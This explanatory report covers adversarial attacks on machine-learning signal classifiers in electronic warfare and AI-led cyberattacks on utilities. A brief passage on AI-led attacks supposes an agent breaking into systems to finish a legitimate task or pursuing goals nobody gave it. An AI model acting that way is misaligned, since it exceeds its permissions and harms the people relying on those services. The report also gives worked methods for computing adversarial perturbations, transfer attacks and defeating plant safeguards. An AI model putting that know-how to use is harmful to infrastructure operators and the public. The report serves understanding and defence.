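# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in electronic warfare, and AI-led attacks on critical infrastructure

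## How electronic warfare uses machine learning and how infrastructure is controlled

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, disrupt, deceive or protect radios, radars and navigation. EW equipment increasingly relies on machine learning to interpret the signals it receives, and an opponent can mislead a trained model in ways that were not possible with older equipment. Power, water and communications networks run on different computers, and their operators face AI agents that can carry out much of a cyberattack.

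This raises two questions. The first is how an opponent can fool EW systems that use machine learning, and whether the methods work outside a laboratory. Researchers study this mostly by computing deceptive signals and sometimes by transmitting them. The second is how far AI could lead an attack on infrastructure, up to cutting off a service or breaking the equipment that provides it. Researchers study this by investigating real intrusions and by running AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attacks and defences.

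### From a radar pulse to a countermeasure

US military doctrine divides EW into three tasks. Support means intercepting and analysing transmissions. Protection means keeping one's own forces and equipment working, for instance by counter-jamming or limiting their emissions. Attack means jamming or deceiving the other side's radars and radios. The webinar *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) describes these tasks as a loop in which sensing informs a decision to attack or protect, and further sensing checks whether the effect was as expected.

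Suppose an aircraft flies into the beam of an unknown emitter (any device that transmits a radio or radar signal). The aircraft's antenna picks up a pulse, and its receiver converts the pulse into I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the signal's amplitude and phase over time. For amplitude A and phase φ, I = A cos φ and Q = A sin φ, so a signal of amplitude 2 gives (2, 0) at phase zero and (0, 2) a quarter of a cycle later. Even a short pulse produces many samples. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50-microsecond pulses that swept across 40 MHz of bandwidth. Capturing that bandwidth takes at least 40 million pairs a second, so each pulse produces at least 2,000 pairs.

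Pulses from several radars usually arrive mixed together. The conventional way to separate them is to summarize each pulse in a "pulse descriptor word", then use software to sort the pulses by emitter. According to *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025), the descriptor word holds values such as arrival time, width, angle of arrival, amplitude and frequency. Sorting is difficult because modern radars deliberately vary the spacing of their pulses, some pulses go missing and stray ones appear. In *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings for open-world radar pulse* (2026), a learned sorter under its default settings had an F1 score of about 0.75 on synthetic data with 30% of the pulses missing. F1 combines missed and false assignments, and a perfect score is 1.

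Next comes the signal classifier, a trained model that labels the received signal by its modulation, its emitter or the type of jamming it contains. Modulation is the pattern in which a transmitter varies its signal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, write the received samples as

r = G(Q_k, η) + n

where Q_k is one of K candidate modulations, n is noise, and η gathers everything else that alters the signal on its way, such as fading, timing errors and the Doppler shift from movement. The classifier has to recover k from r. One can calculate how probable r would be under each candidate and pick the best, which is optimal in theory but expensive and fragile when conditions change. Or experts can choose a few telling measurements and feed them to a simple statistical model, which is cheap but does poorly on faint signals. Deep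 learning can work directly on the I/Q samples and find its own features, given enough labelled examples.

Some classifiers aim to recognise an individual transmitter by the tiny flaws its circuits leave in the signal. For this task, White and colleagues recorded 12 software-defined radios on four receiver channels over three sessions, one of them with the transmitters at altered temperatures. A model that has learned to recognise the transmitter should give the same answer on another channel, on another day or with a warmer radio, but a model that has learned the receiver's quirks will not.

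After labeling a radar, the system judges the threat and picks a response. A radar that switches on, changes its waveform and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft is a greater threat than one sweeping the horizon. The response may be noise, false echoes, a change of course or no action. If the label is wrong, the system can pick a countermeasure suited to a different radar.

### A library of known emitters and a system that learns

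For most of the history of radar, identifying a radar from its signal needed no machine learning. Britain's Chain Home, the first operational military radar, sent 25 pulses a second in 1938, each 20 microseconds long, and its hardware allowed little variation. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes traditional identification as a "memory game". The receiver measures properties of a signal, such as its frequency, pulse rate and pulse length, and looks for a match in a library that analysts have compiled from earlier encounters.

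Electronic warfare systems depend on an up-to-date library of known radar signals. When the RAND team examined the Air Force's process in 2021, updating the library took at least several weeks and often months, and routine changes to the flight software took up to two years. The team concluded that against the most advanced threats, the whole cycle of sensing, recognising and responding had to fit into seconds or minutes. This speed is needed because radars that set their waveforms in software can change them from one pulse to the next, or send something close to random noise that no list of standard parameters describes.

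One answer is adaptive electronic warfare (EW), which adds rules to the library for variations that engineers can foresee, such as a damaged antenna. Cognitive EW uses machine learning to interpret unfamiliar signals and choose a response, and it may keep learning during the mission. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare*, forces had begun testing and evaluating some cognitive tools but had not yet put them into full operational use.

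Vedula and colleagues stress that cognitive systems still need training on library data, and they describe labelled, good-quality signals from real operations as scarce. Haigh works around this scarcity with a hybrid approach in which engineers train a deep network before the mission and freeze it, and the system retrains only a small final stage in flight. She wants the system to learn this quickly because a rarely used radar mode may prove lethal before anyone has observed it twice.

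The two designs also fail differently. A library-based system registers when a signal has no match, but a trained model returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, unless its designers add a way to flag uncertainty. If the model learns in flight, the enemy's transmissions become part of its training data. Vedula and colleagues raise two further concerns that don't involve an attacker. Two aircraft with the same software might learn different things and classify the same emitter differently, one as a threat and the other not. On a test range, the system might learn the quirks of the range's simulators instead of those of the radars they imitate.

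### Jamming, false echoes and deception of a model

Ordinary jamming overpowers a signal with noise. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, explain that a noise jammer raises the background noise at a radar receiver until the signal-to-noise ratio is too low to detect or track the target. The same approach works against a radio, where the jammer drowns out the message.

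Ordinary deception works by imitation. The jammer intercepts the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back. If the radar transmits s(t), the received signal is a sum of altered copies plus noise:

r(t) = Σ A_i s(t − τ_i) e^{j(2πf_i t + φ_i)} + η(t)

The copy with i = 0 is the real echo, the others are false targets, and η is noise. The delay τ_i sets the apparent distance, and the frequency shift f_i sets the apparent speed. A radar calculates distance as half the delay times the speed of light, so an extra 10 microseconds puts a false target 1.5 km farther away. The false echo only has to pass the radar's detection threshold, and need not be stronger than the real one. Since the 1990s, digital memories have let jammers store a pulse and replay an almost perfect copy, either to crowd a search radar with false targets or to draw an established track away from the real aircraft. The equivalent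 attack on satellite navigation is spoofing, in which counterfeit signals make a receiver miscalculate its position or the time.

Neither side needs machine learning for any of this. A false echo deceives any radar that measures distance from an echo's delay, because a real target at the false distance would return the same signal.

Radar engineers now train classifiers to recognise which type of jamming a radar is facing. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) describes a jammer that adds a small computed signal to its jamming echoes. The echoes affect the radar's measurements, while the added signal is meant to make the classifier mislabel the jamming. The added signal must also survive the radar's filtering, one of several obstacles that arise when a computed signal is transmitted through the air.

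An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output. The change can be small because its effects add up across many input values. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, add up the products and answer "hostile" if the total is above zero. A hostile signal, with inputs of typical size 1, scores 0.4. An attacker who has the weights lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.05. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.0005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5, to −0.1, so the classifier no longer labels the signal "hostile".

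The perturbation-to-signal ratio is the power of the perturbation divided by that of the original signal. Here it is 0.05² = 0.0025, or about −26 decibels. Random noise of the same power would typically move the total by about 0.016, because most of its contributions cancel. Noise would need about 1,000 times as much power, or 2.5 times the power of the signal, to move the total by 0.5. An attacker with full access to a deep network can exploit the same effect by computing which way to push each input, even though the network is not a simple sum.

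### Evasion, probing and poisoning

Evasion means changing the input to a trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies evasion and other attacks by when the attacker acts and what the attacker controls. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts training data to damage the model or to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output whenever a hidden trigger appears. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) applies a backdoor attack to radio.

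Probing means sending inputs to a model and observing its outputs, either to copy the model or to guide an evasion attack. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure applies to models that return a label or a confidence score, as commercial online services do. In electronic warfare, each query is a transmission that may give away the sender's position, and the sender may have only the visible behavior of the opponent's equipment to go on, if it visibly responds at all.

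An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, a black-box attack assumes no access to its internals, and a grey-box attack falls in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and compute a perturbation on it. The perturbation often transfers to the target because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their classes.

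NIST describes white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, so their success rates are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation at all. In one study that NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made without optimisation by cropping, masking or blurring images. An air force has more money and patience than phishing attackers, so the comparison is limited.

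### How a utility controls its equipment

A utility depends on operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT, to monitor and control physical equipment through computers and networks. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes OT's basic unit, the control loop. In a water tank that should stay filled to 3 metres, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that directly operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the reading with the target, or set point, and switches the pump on or off. Operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change the set point.

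A water or power company has many such sites, often far apart. A control centre polls them at fixed intervals, perhaps every few seconds or once a minute, and can send new set points. The messages travel by cable, telephone line, microwave link, satellite or other radio. If the link fails, many field devices can carry on under their own programming, though the operators may no longer see what the devices are doing.

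Operational technology (OT) was once mostly isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. It now uses standard operating systems and network protocols, and companies have linked it to their office networks for business data and remote maintenance. NIST still recommends a firm boundary between the two networks, with firewalls, a buffer network, separate passwords and, in some places, gateways that pass data in only one direction. An intruder who starts from an office computer must cross that boundary before reaching a programmable logic controller (PLC).

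An intruder who reaches the PLC may still be unable to cause lasting physical damage. For example, if the intruder raises the set point of a 5-metre tank to 6 metres, a separate switch that cuts the pump at 4.5 metres still prevents an overflow. The intruder would also have to disable the switch and feed the operators false readings so that nobody takes over by hand. Doing that at a real plant requires understanding the process as well as the computers. Hazardous plants often have an independent safety system with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

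NIST acknowledges that these protections have weak points. Some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system they are supposed to back up. Engineers install redundant equipment to guard against chance failures, but it may not protect against someone who attacks the main unit and the spare together.

An attack can also do serious harm without damaging equipment. An open breaker cuts power until someone closes it, as happened in Ukraine in 2015, and a long outage harms people. So three claims need separate evidence: that an attacker reached a controller, that a service stopped, and that equipment was damaged in a way that takes weeks or months to repair.

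### From AI-assisted to AI-led attacks

In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the operation and AI helps with tasks such as writing code. In an AI-led attack, AI chooses and carries out most of the steps, whether or not a person set the goal. Real cases fall between a criminal who asks a chatbot to fix a script and an agent that receives a target and works through the network alone.

*Cybersecurity Researchers* (Campus Technology, 2026) summarised a report by the security firm Check Point on intrusions in which AI carried out the exploitation itself, issuing thousands of commands over dozens of sessions with minimal human direction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted misuse of Anthropic's models across 832 banned accounts by the attackers' techniques. Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations and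 that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The company selected those accounts because it had enough detail to assess them, so they show what some attackers do but cannot be used to estimate the share of all attacks that AI leads.

AI models have also become more capable. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This shows that a model can do one of the hardest parts of an intrusion by itself. Office computers and many control centres run this kind of software, but an attacker who exploits it still needs to know which valves or other equipment to target.

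Investigators often have to guess where an incident falls on the scale. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that AI assistance frequently leaves no trace in the records they have. Sophos could show it in one case only because the attackers had left their development tools on a device the firm could examine. Counts of AI-assisted attacks are therefore probably too low, and finding no sign of AI does not rule it out.

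The attacks at the far end of the scale are ones that no person ordered. An agent with a legitimate task might break into a system to finish it, or an AI system might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The banned accounts don't show how likely such attacks are, because they belonged to people who meant to do harm. These attacks also need different defences, since banning accounts can stop malicious customers but not an agent that its owner trusts and has given passwords.

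### Where the two subjects meet

Attacks on signals and attacks on infrastructure overlap in systems that depend on radio, precise timing or machine learning. Jamming can cut a utility off from remote sites that it reaches by radio, and spoofing can give a false time to equipment that sets its clock by navigation satellites. If a company uses a trained model to detect faults or adjust its equipment, an attacker can try to evade or poison that model, as they might with an air force's signal classifier.

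NIST's guide describes how the first kind of failure could spread. A disruption of the microwave network that serves a power grid's control system leaves operators unable to monitor or command part of the grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into a blackout that also stops water treatment and fuel pipelines. All of this can happen without AI or an intruder inside the network.

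Even so, results on either subject are not evidence about the other. For example, fooling a radio classifier in 90% of trials does not show whether an AI agent could get from an office network to a PLC.

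## Attacks computed on recorded radio signals

Most attacks on signal classifiers happen entirely inside a computer. A researcher takes a recorded or simulated signal, calculates a small change to the stored numbers and runs the result through the classifier. Because this needs no transmitter, one study can test thousands of signals at many strengths. Some of the field's most striking success rates come from these tests.

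### Computing a perturbation

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. During training, the signals stay fixed and the software adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the signal to push the loss up. If x is the signal, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

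maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no value in δ larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the power of the perturbation low. Without it, the attack could amount to ordinary jamming.

The quickest method takes a single step. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in which each input value would have to move to raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

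Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method, and they first used it on images.

Another example uses a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs. It has 256 inputs, each +1 or −1, and every weight is +1/16 or −1/16. As before, a score above zero means "hostile". If 140 of the products of input and weight are positive and 116 are negative, the score is 24/16 = 1.5. The gradient of a linear classifier depends only on the weights, so the attacker moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.1/16 = 0.00625, so all 256 together lower it by 1.6, to −0.1, and the label flips. The perturbation-to-signal ratio is 0.1² = 0.01, or −20 dB. Random noise of the same power typically shifts the score by √256 × 0.00625 = 0.1, one fifteenth of the 1.5 needed to bring it to zero.

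In a deep network, the gradient changes as the attacker alters the signal, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong partway through. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps. After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient and cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. This would gain nothing on the linear classifier, because its gradient has the same direction everywhere.

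The attacker can also drop the fixed limit and search for the smallest change that works:

minimise the size of δ, provided that f(x + δ) ≠ y

DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini and Wagner method runs a longer optimisation that balances a small change against a high chance of a wrong label. In the linear example, any change above 1.5/16 = 0.09375 per value (−20.6 dB) is enough to change the label. A change just above this threshold saves the attacker a little power and leaves the altered signal barely on the wrong side of the boundary. Both effects matter for transfer and defence.

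### Accuracy before and after an attack

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) first applied adversarial attacks to radio in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. They attacked a network that recognised modulation, once with full knowledge of it (a white-box attack) and once without, and concluded that such classifiers were "extremely susceptible". They used RML2016.10a, a public dataset that researchers still use, which contains 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulations. Each signal is 128 I/Q pairs long. When the noise had a tenth of the signal's power, a white-box attack with a perturbation no stronger than the noise reduced accuracy to 0%.

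Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, applied the plain one-step method to the same network and dataset and got about 40% under comparable conditions. Sadeghi and Larsson adapted ε while generating each perturbation, which probably explains much of the gap. The size of the drop depends a good deal on how much effort the attacker puts into the perturbation.

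Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on simulated transmissions to tell Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals apart. One recurrent network, which processes the samples in order, was right about 91% of the time without an attack. The one-step attack reduced this to 12.82%, and DeepFool reduced it to 8.13% at similar power, both with a perturbation below a tenth of the signal's power. Guessing among the three labels would be right 33% of the time. A convolutional network, which applies the same short filters along the whole signal, was right 97% of the time on clean signals but became less accurate than the recurrent networks as the attack grew stronger.

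Some of the lowest accuracies in such studies come from perturbations that are not very small. On RML2016.10a, Zhang and colleagues cut accuracy from roughly 80% to 10% with their strongest setting, an ε of 0.005. They treat a perturbation as hidden when it is at least 10 dB below the signal, which on this dataset means an ε below 0.002. Because power grows with the square of ε, the strongest setting is about 8 dB above that limit and has more than half the power of the signal.

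Attacks on classifiers that identify individual transmitters seem to need far less power. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded 20 devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and other small equipment. The devices, in two groups of ten, transmitted to a software-defined radio two metres away in an office. A convolutional network identified the devices in one group with 97.6% accuracy. A repeated-step, white-box attack at −30 dB, one thousandth of the signal's power, reduced its accuracy to 5.2%. Random noise of equal power had hardly any effect. This task is probably more fragile than recognising modulation because the flaws that distinguish transmitters of the same model are slight, so a classifier that can detect them has to be sensitive to slight changes.

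Two figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. Ma and colleagues report that the repeated-step attack succeeds 96.2% of the time at −54 dB. Their result at −30 dB, with about 250 times the power, works out to 94.8%, although they report that success rises with power. The −30 dB result is safer to rely on, and it still shows a damaging attack.

To pass for a particular device, an intruder has to make the classifier name that device, which was harder than causing an arbitrary error. With the perturbation at −30 dB relative to the signal, the classifier identified 21.3% of the packets as the chosen device. The share rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation has almost a third of the signal's power.

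All of these attacks require a new perturbation for each signal, which an attacker would rarely have time to compute during a live transmission. Ma and colleagues therefore also computed a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for every packet. Its success rate levels off at 90% because a strong enough pattern makes the classifier assign every packet to the same one of the ten devices, and that label is still correct for the packets that device sent.

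The power a universal pattern needs depends heavily on the network. With full knowledge of the target, an attacker could make an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, misclassify about 80% of packets at −40 dB. Against the convolutional network, Ma and colleagues needed −16 dB, about 250 times as much power, to reach 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with their protocol classifiers, so choosing one type of network over another is not a dependable protection.

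### Attacking a model without access to it

An opponent in the field would usually have to work from a surrogate, and an imperfect surrogate weakens the attack. In the linear example, suppose the attacker's copy has the right sign for 224 of the 256 weights and the wrong sign for the other 32. A change of 0.1 per value then lowers the score at 224 values and raises it at 32, so the score falls by 1.2 instead of 1.6 and the label stays the same. The attacker needs more than 0.125 per value, or about −18 dB, to flip it. With half the signs wrong, the perturbation would have no effect on the score on average.

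Zhang and colleagues tested this by reducing the attacker's knowledge in stages. When the surrogate had the same design as the target and differed only in the random numbers that started its training, the one-step attack cut the protocol classifier's accuracy to 19.69%, compared with 12.82% for full knowledge. When the surrogate was convolutional and the target recurrent, accuracy was 48.35%. An attacker who didn't know the target's design could therefore still lower accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, about half the drop with full knowledge.

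DeepFool transferred less reliably because it stops as soon as the signal crosses the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. On the linear classifier, the smallest change that fools the surrogate that has 32 wrong signs would lower the target's score of 1.5 by only 1.125, which is not enough to fool the target. The one-step attack looks weaker, but it changes the signal more than is needed to fool the surrogate, which helps when the attacker's information about the target is poor.

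Ma and colleagues computed universal perturbations on six networks, two convolutional and four recurrent (two LSTMs and two GRUs), and tried each perturbation on all six. Success rates ranged from 49.4% to 90.1%, and nearly every combination of recurrent networks reached the 90% ceiling. The results only partly support Ma and colleagues' explanation that success depends on how similar the surrogate and target are, because some targets are easier to fool whatever the surrogate. The two convolutional networks differed by just two layers, yet perturbations made on one fooled the other only 52.3% or 57.4% of the time, depending on which was the surrogate. The same perturbations did better against every recurrent network, and those made on one of the GRUs fooled both convolutional networks about 87% of the time.

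The attacker in these tests had trained on signals from the victim's own devices. Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker one group of ten LoRa devices and the victim the other. They also used a different type of network for the surrogate and tested on signals recorded about five months after those used to compute the pattern. They simulated the delay of an attacker who must detect a packet before interfering with it, so the pattern covered only part of each packet. At −18 dB, the victim's network misclassified 81.7% of packets, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 80.5%. The result is worrying for anyone who protects a sensor network this way, because an attacker can buy similar devices and prepare the attack in advance.

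Ma and colleagues describe this attacker as having "almost no prior knowledge" of the victim, which is a slight overstatement because both sides recorded their signals with the same model of receiver and processed them in the same way before classification. LoRa is also a public standard with cheap hardware. An air force trying to imitate an opponent's radar classifier would have to guess the receiver, the processing and perhaps the list of labels. None of these studies measures how well attacks would transfer if the attacker had to make such guesses.

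### Defences

The modulation studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly treat the vulnerability as established and focus on defences. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked signals with their correct labels to the training data. The model then learns to classify slightly altered versions of each signal correctly, as well as the original.

Retraining a classifier on perturbed signals works best against the attack the engineers anticipated. Zhang and colleagues retrained their modulation classifier on perturbations of one strength. Accuracy improved when the attacker used a similar strength, but could be worse than with no retraining when the strength was very different. They then built a two-stage system. One network estimates the perturbation's strength as one of four levels, including none, and passes the signal to a classifier trained on that level. The estimate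 was exactly right 72% of the time and within one level 96.75% of the time. Under the strongest attack, classification accuracy rose from about 10% to about 60%. On clean signals with little noise, it was about 76%, a loss of a few percentage points.

The benefit shrank when the attack method differed from the one used in training. Training on one-step perturbations gained only 8% against DeepFool. Training on DeepFool brought accuracy under that attack to 57%, but a defender can do this only by knowing or guessing the attack method in advance.

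Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, tried to prepare a classifier for attacks not used in its training. They paired five attack methods with eleven surrogate networks and trained on 50 of the 55 combinations. In each round, they adapted the model to signals from one combination, tested it on more signals from that combination, and adjusted the starting weights to improve the next adaptation. The final test used the five remaining combinations and a different dataset, RML2018.01A, which has longer signals and harsher simulated conditions.

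A model trained only on clean signals mislabelled 79.6% of the test signals. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this to 66.0%, and the new method to 53.6%. When the model could also adapt to the new dataset with ten labelled signals for each modulation, the error fell to 39.1%. These gains are real, but the model trained on clean signals did only slightly better than guessing, which is wrong 85.7% of the time with seven modulations. Every attack method had appeared in training, since each was paired with eleven networks and only five combinations were left out, so the attacks were less novel than "unseen" suggests. The attack and the change of dataset were also tested together, so the results do not show how much harm each did.

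Other defences try to clean the signal before it reaches the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it, ideally without the perturbation. It raised accuracy to about 50% against their weak perturbations, but accuracy fell to nearly 10% as the attack grew stronger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, adapted a more recent technique from image generation. They mix a clean signal x with random noise n,

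x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n

and train a network to recover x from the mixture for many values of t. In use, the defender feeds in the received signal and tells the network to treat it as a mixture with some chosen t. A low t makes the network remove more. Training never involves an attacked signal, which makes it cheap: 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training.

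Liu and colleagues tested the defence on signals from RML2018.01A in 24 modulations, with the noise at a tenth of the signal's power. The choice of t decides how much ordinary accuracy the defender gives up:

| Setting t | Accuracy without attack | Under the mildest repeated-step attack | Under the strongest DeepFool attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.69% | 38.97% | 34.22% |
| 0.80 | 53.50% | 44.97% | 50.46% |
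| 0.85 | 70.00% | 42.30% | 60.12% |
| 0.90 | 80.39% | 37.89% | 71.50% |

At 0.70 the attack makes almost no difference, because the denoiser has already removed much of what distinguishes one modulation from another. DeepFool, by contrast, is easy to undo because it leaves the signal barely across the decision boundary, and a small change moves it back.

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 after testing nine settings against these attacks. At that setting, they report relative gains in accuracy over adversarial training of at least 20.58% under repeated-step attacks and 10.20% on clean signals. With accuracies near 40%, the gain under attack can be as small as seven percentage points. On clean signals, the denoiser reached 70% and adversarial training roughly 63.5%. The advantage was larger against DeepFool, where the denoiser kept 60.12% accuracy and adversarial training 30.16%. The denoiser's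 accuracy fell to 22.83% against the strongest attack with momentum, a variant of the repeated-step method that carries over part of each previous step.

A defender might instead try to detect attacked signals and treat only those. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, trained a detector on RML2016.10a that passed about 97% of clean signals. It caught almost all repeated-step attacks of medium or high strength, but fewer Carlini and Wagner attacks. For the signals it flags, the system estimates how much each of the 128 sample positions helps or hurts the correct label, deletes the most harmful positions and retrains the classifier on signals with the same gaps. Against one repeated-step attack, this raised accuracy by about 15% at the lowest strength and 51% at the highest.

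Finding the harmful positions, however, requires signals of known modulation that have gone through the same attack. Dong and colleagues assume that the sender transmits a few such signals first. Two cooperating radios could arrange this, but a receiver trying to identify an enemy's transmitter could not.

Few of these results show much about how a defence performs against an attacker who knows of it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who copies the original classifier, including its weights, and a defender who then retrains it. Owfi and colleagues computed their attacks on surrogates that had no defence. Liu and colleagues report no test in which the attacker took the denoiser into account. Such an attacker would treat the denoiser D as part of the target and maximise L(f(D(x + δ)), y) instead of L(f(x + δ), y). AutoAttack, a set of four methods that researchers combine to make evaluations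 more demanding, did less damage to the defended system than the simple attack with momentum at every strength Liu and colleagues tried, which may be a sign that their tests were too easy.

This is a serious gap because, as Zhang and colleagues note, researchers have often overcome new defences by designing stronger attacks. Certified defences avoid this problem by guaranteeing that no perturbation below a given size can change the label. But Zhang and colleagues doubt their value in radio, where it is hard to set a meaningful limit on the size of the attacker's perturbation. The published gains are therefore best read as protection against an attacker who has not studied the defence.

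### What editing the data leaves out

In nearly all of these tests, the attacker edits the classifier's input directly. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, distinguish this direct access from an attack over the air, and note that Sadeghi and Larsson did not apply a model of the radio channel to their perturbations. A perturbation sent over the air would have to pass through that channel and arrive synchronized with the signal, and both requirements can make it less effective.

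The fingerprinting study used real LoRa packets, but Ma and colleagues never transmitted a perturbation. They added it to a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequencies change over time, rather than to the I/Q samples. By that stage, the software had synchronised and normalised the signal and removed most of the channel's influence. The ratio of −30 dB therefore compares values in the spectrogram, and does not necessarily correspond to a transmission 30 dB weaker than the victim's. Some changes to a spectrogram may not correspond to any waveform that a transmitter could send.

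The datasets also differ greatly from the conditions in which a military receiver operates. RML2016.10a, RML2018.01A and the Wi-Fi, LTE, 5G and LoRa sets contain communications signals. Huang and colleagues separately list complications specific to radar returns, including clutter and the way a target scatters the pulse. An attack on a radar's classifier would have to work despite those too.

Editing recorded signals directly is still a fair way to look for weaknesses, since a classifier that withstands it should also withstand a perturbation of the same size that arrives distorted. But it is an odd model of an attack, because an intruder who could alter the data inside a receiver might also be able to change the label, and so would hardly need a perturbation.

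## Tests with transmitted signals and radar processing

An attacker can control exactly what the classifier receives by editing a stored recording, but not by transmitting a signal, because the signal changes after it leaves the antenna. The perturbation fades, bounces off buildings and terrain, and arrives at a time and phase that the attacker cannot set precisely. The receiver then filters it, amplifies it by an unknown amount and rounds it to the levels its converter can record. The perturbation may also corrupt any message the attacker is sending.

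### The cost of a phase error

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how much phase matters. Its 256 inputs can stand for 128 I/Q pairs. It gives the hostile signal a score of 1.5, and a perturbation of 0.1 per value lowers the score by 1.6, to −0.1, which flips the label. Now suppose the same perturbation arrives with a phase error θ. The error rotates every I/Q pair of the perturbation by θ, and only the part that still points in the intended direction lowers the score:

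drop in score = 1.6 × cos θ

At a phase error of 60 degrees, the cosine is one half, so the score falls by 0.8, to 0.7, and the label stays "hostile". At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect, whatever its power. At 180 degrees it raises the score to 3.1, making the correct label more secure. In this example, the attack works only if the error is below about 20 degrees, which would happen about one time in nine if the phase were random. Doubling the perturbation's amplitude, which takes four times the power, makes up for an error of 60 degrees.

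Tiny movements cause errors of this size. At 10 GHz, a typical radar frequency, the wavelength is 3 cm, so moving a jammer 5 mm closer to the receiver shifts its signal's phase by 60 degrees. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers that distance in 25 microseconds, about the length of a radar pulse. If the aircraft transmits both the signal and the perturbation, their phases shift together and this error does not arise, so the problem is much harder for an attacker who has to disturb someone else's signal.

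### Simulated receivers

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes how to evaluate an attack made by radio. The sender adds a perturbation to its own transmission so that an eavesdropper's classifier will mistake the modulation, but the friendly receiver must still be able to decode the message. The study therefore measured both the classifier's accuracy and the bit error rate, the share of bits that the friendly receiver decodes wrongly. Its "over the air" tests only simulated the radio path, with noise, tuning errors and timing errors. They also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the eavesdropper's classifier.

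The attack worked best with BPSK, a simple modulation that sends one bit at a time. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal, or 40% of its power, cut the classifier's accuracy to about 0% with no noticeable increase in bit errors, but only when the signal was more than 15 dB above the noise. With more noise, the sender needed about 2 dB of extra transmission power to keep the bit error rate unchanged when the perturbation was 8 dB below the signal. Even then, an eavesdropper whose signal was 10 dB above the noise identified the modulation correctly 20% of the time.

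The trade-off was worse for modulations that carry more bits per symbol. With 16-QAM, which carries four, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16% of the friendly receiver's bits even without noise. In many such cases, the attack hurt the sender more than the eavesdropper.

All three simulated receiver effects could weaken the attack. Noise lowered its success for three of the four modulations tested. When the eavesdropper's receiver was off frequency by 0.1% of its sampling rate, its accuracy under attack rose by about 10%. The attacker had computed the perturbation for a particular window of 128 samples, so timing also mattered. Starting the window four samples late raised accuracy by 20% when the perturbation was 12 dB below the signal, though the same shift hardly affected the classification of clean signals.

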